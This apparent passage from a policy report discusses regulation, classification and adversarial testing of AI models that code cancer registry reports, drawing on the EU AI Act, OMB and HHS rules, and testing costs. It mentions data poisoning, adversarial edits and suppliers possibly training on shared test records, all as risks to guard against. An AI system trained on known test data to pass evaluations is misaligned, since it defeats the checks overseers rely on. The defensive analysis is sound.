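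Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Safeguards must, where appropriate, address attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. It sets no minimum score, so reaching a particular worst-case recall would not by itself satisfy it.

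These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

#### Official statistics

The quality criteria in European law on official statistics include accuracy, timeliness and comparability. These can conflict: a faster coding method can make new figures less comparable with earlier ones. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, offices should measure and document errors, and correct and publicise mistakes in published figures as soon as possible. The Code doesn't set a minimum score for coding models, but an office that follows it would still have good reason to publish an evaluation like the French one.

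#### Security guidance

Much of the guidance on AI security is not specific to clinical coding. In the United States, HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) applies the federal government's standard security controls through an "authority to operate", a formal approval for each system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks also describes possible defences, but following it is voluntary.

The UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is also voluntary. Developers who follow it test for security before release, monitor the system in use and test each major update as they would a new version. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 covers clinical risks when an organisation deploys health software. A hospital could record a harmful coding error as a hazard under that standard and use the adversarial test as evidence about it.

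### The official view of the US registries' project

OMB's memorandum applies to AI that federal agencies develop, use or buy, or that others develop for them. The sources of risk it lists include someone deliberately making an AI system misclassify an input. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. HHS told its divisions to meet these requirements by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI until they did.

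Whether the requirements apply to the cancer registries' model depends on its classification. HHS listed the project as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting in its 2024 inventory. OMB has since replaced those two categories with a single one, "high-impact", and HHS has published a 2025 inventory.

There are good arguments for the 2024 classification. The model reads reports that pathologists have already written, and registrars still code most reports. Patients' doctors decide on treatment, and nobody gains or loses a benefit because of a registry code. Most errors affect a table of counts. OMB presumes that AI for "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment" is high-impact, and registration is none of these.

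One argument against it is scale. NCI describes the surveillance programme as covering 48% of the US population, so a consistent error could distort the figures that guide screening and research. Another is that a registry can also use the same codes for trial matching or alerts. OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so keeping a person involved doesn't rule out that classification. Its account of risk also includes a system that "silently declines to take an action", as a model does when it marks a cancer report non-reportable.

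The classification seems reasonable for a model that only codes tumours for national statistics. It is hard to defend if the codes trigger care, or if the software discards reports without anyone checking a sample of them. A single label for the whole project cannot distinguish between these uses.

The label is also poor evidence of how much testing has been done. The same 2024 entry listed no authority to operate for an AI system and only "limited documentation" for review within the agency, and the privacy assessment was still under way. The entry had "no" for whether the AI disseminates information to the public and "N/A" for information-quality rules, although the codes feed published statistics. FedScoop counted only two uses with the stricter high-impact label in HHS's 2025 inventory, less than 1%, compared with 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some difference is to be expected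 because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals.

### The cost of testing

A small registry could reasonably object that it lacks the staff time for this testing. The adversarial test in the worked example used 1,450 reports. Two people each spending four minutes coding every report would take about 193 hours in total, and the blind reading of altered and unaltered reports would add 24. The lower published estimate is that automatic coding saves 14,000 hours a year across 19 registries, or about 740 each. One test would therefore use up nearly a third of an average registry's first-year saving, not counting programming, and in a small registry it could take more time than the model saves.

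The French national office decides how many death certificates to code by hand based on the staff available to meet its deadline. For 2023 deaths, it selected 10,296 certificates whose contributing causes seemed unreliable, but never got to the last 2,576.

A registry that insists on perfect tests before deploying a model could leave health officials with figures almost two years old, because American registries traditionally submit their data 22 months after the end of the diagnosis year. Ding and colleagues describe a pilot that used AI on pathology reports and submitted data after about two months, with incidence rates comparable to the standard ones after adjustment for late reports. But they caution that relying only on the fast method leaves less time for validation, so errors and missing cases could go unnoticed.

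The objection is strongest against a full test for every model, which the tiers do not require. A registry that codes easy records automatically can start by testing for two or three harmful errors and checking how the model handles the abbreviations its own laboratories use. The objection is much weaker for software that discards reports, because without testing, the savings may come from discarding cancer reports that no one has read. A registry that can't check a sample of its discarded reports should not let software discard them.

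### Sharing the work

Registries that use the same model can share much of the work of testing it. One team can maintain the attack software and the list of approved edits, while each registry supplies labelled reports. Pooling reports helps most with rare cancers. If 19 registries each contribute 50 reports of gum cancer, the test has 950. If the model misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.3%, compared with about 6% for one registry's 50 reports, provided the failures are independent.

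Privacy rules may prevent registries from pooling their reports, but each registry can run the same test program on its own computers and return only the counts. Ding and colleagues describe Nordcan.R, a tool that produces Nordic cancer statistics this way, without moving identifiable data out of each registry. According to its AI strategy, HHS plans shared computing power, models and test environments for its own divisions, so state registries would need an arrangement to use them.

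If a joint test overlooks a fault, every registry that relies on the test will have that fault. The test may also miss failures that only one registry's templates cause. Each registry should therefore add a short silent trial and a test of its own laboratories' wording. Suppliers may also learn the shared records, so the team should keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. OMB similarly advises agencies to check that vendors are not training on known test data.

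None of this works without the supplier's cooperation, which is easiest to obtain before signing a contract. The registry should ask for:

- access to the scores, and a supervised white-box test by an independent tester;
- notice of every change, with time to retest before it takes effect;
- stored versions, and help with recoding after a fault;
- a ban on training with the registry's records or test set unless it agrees;
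- the right to share test results with other registries.

If a vendor refuses access to the model, OMB allows agencies to query the service themselves or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. Querying is better for an adversarial test because the registry can keep its edits and correct labels private. A registry that can do neither has no independent evidence of how the model behaves under attack, and should use the model only to suggest codes.
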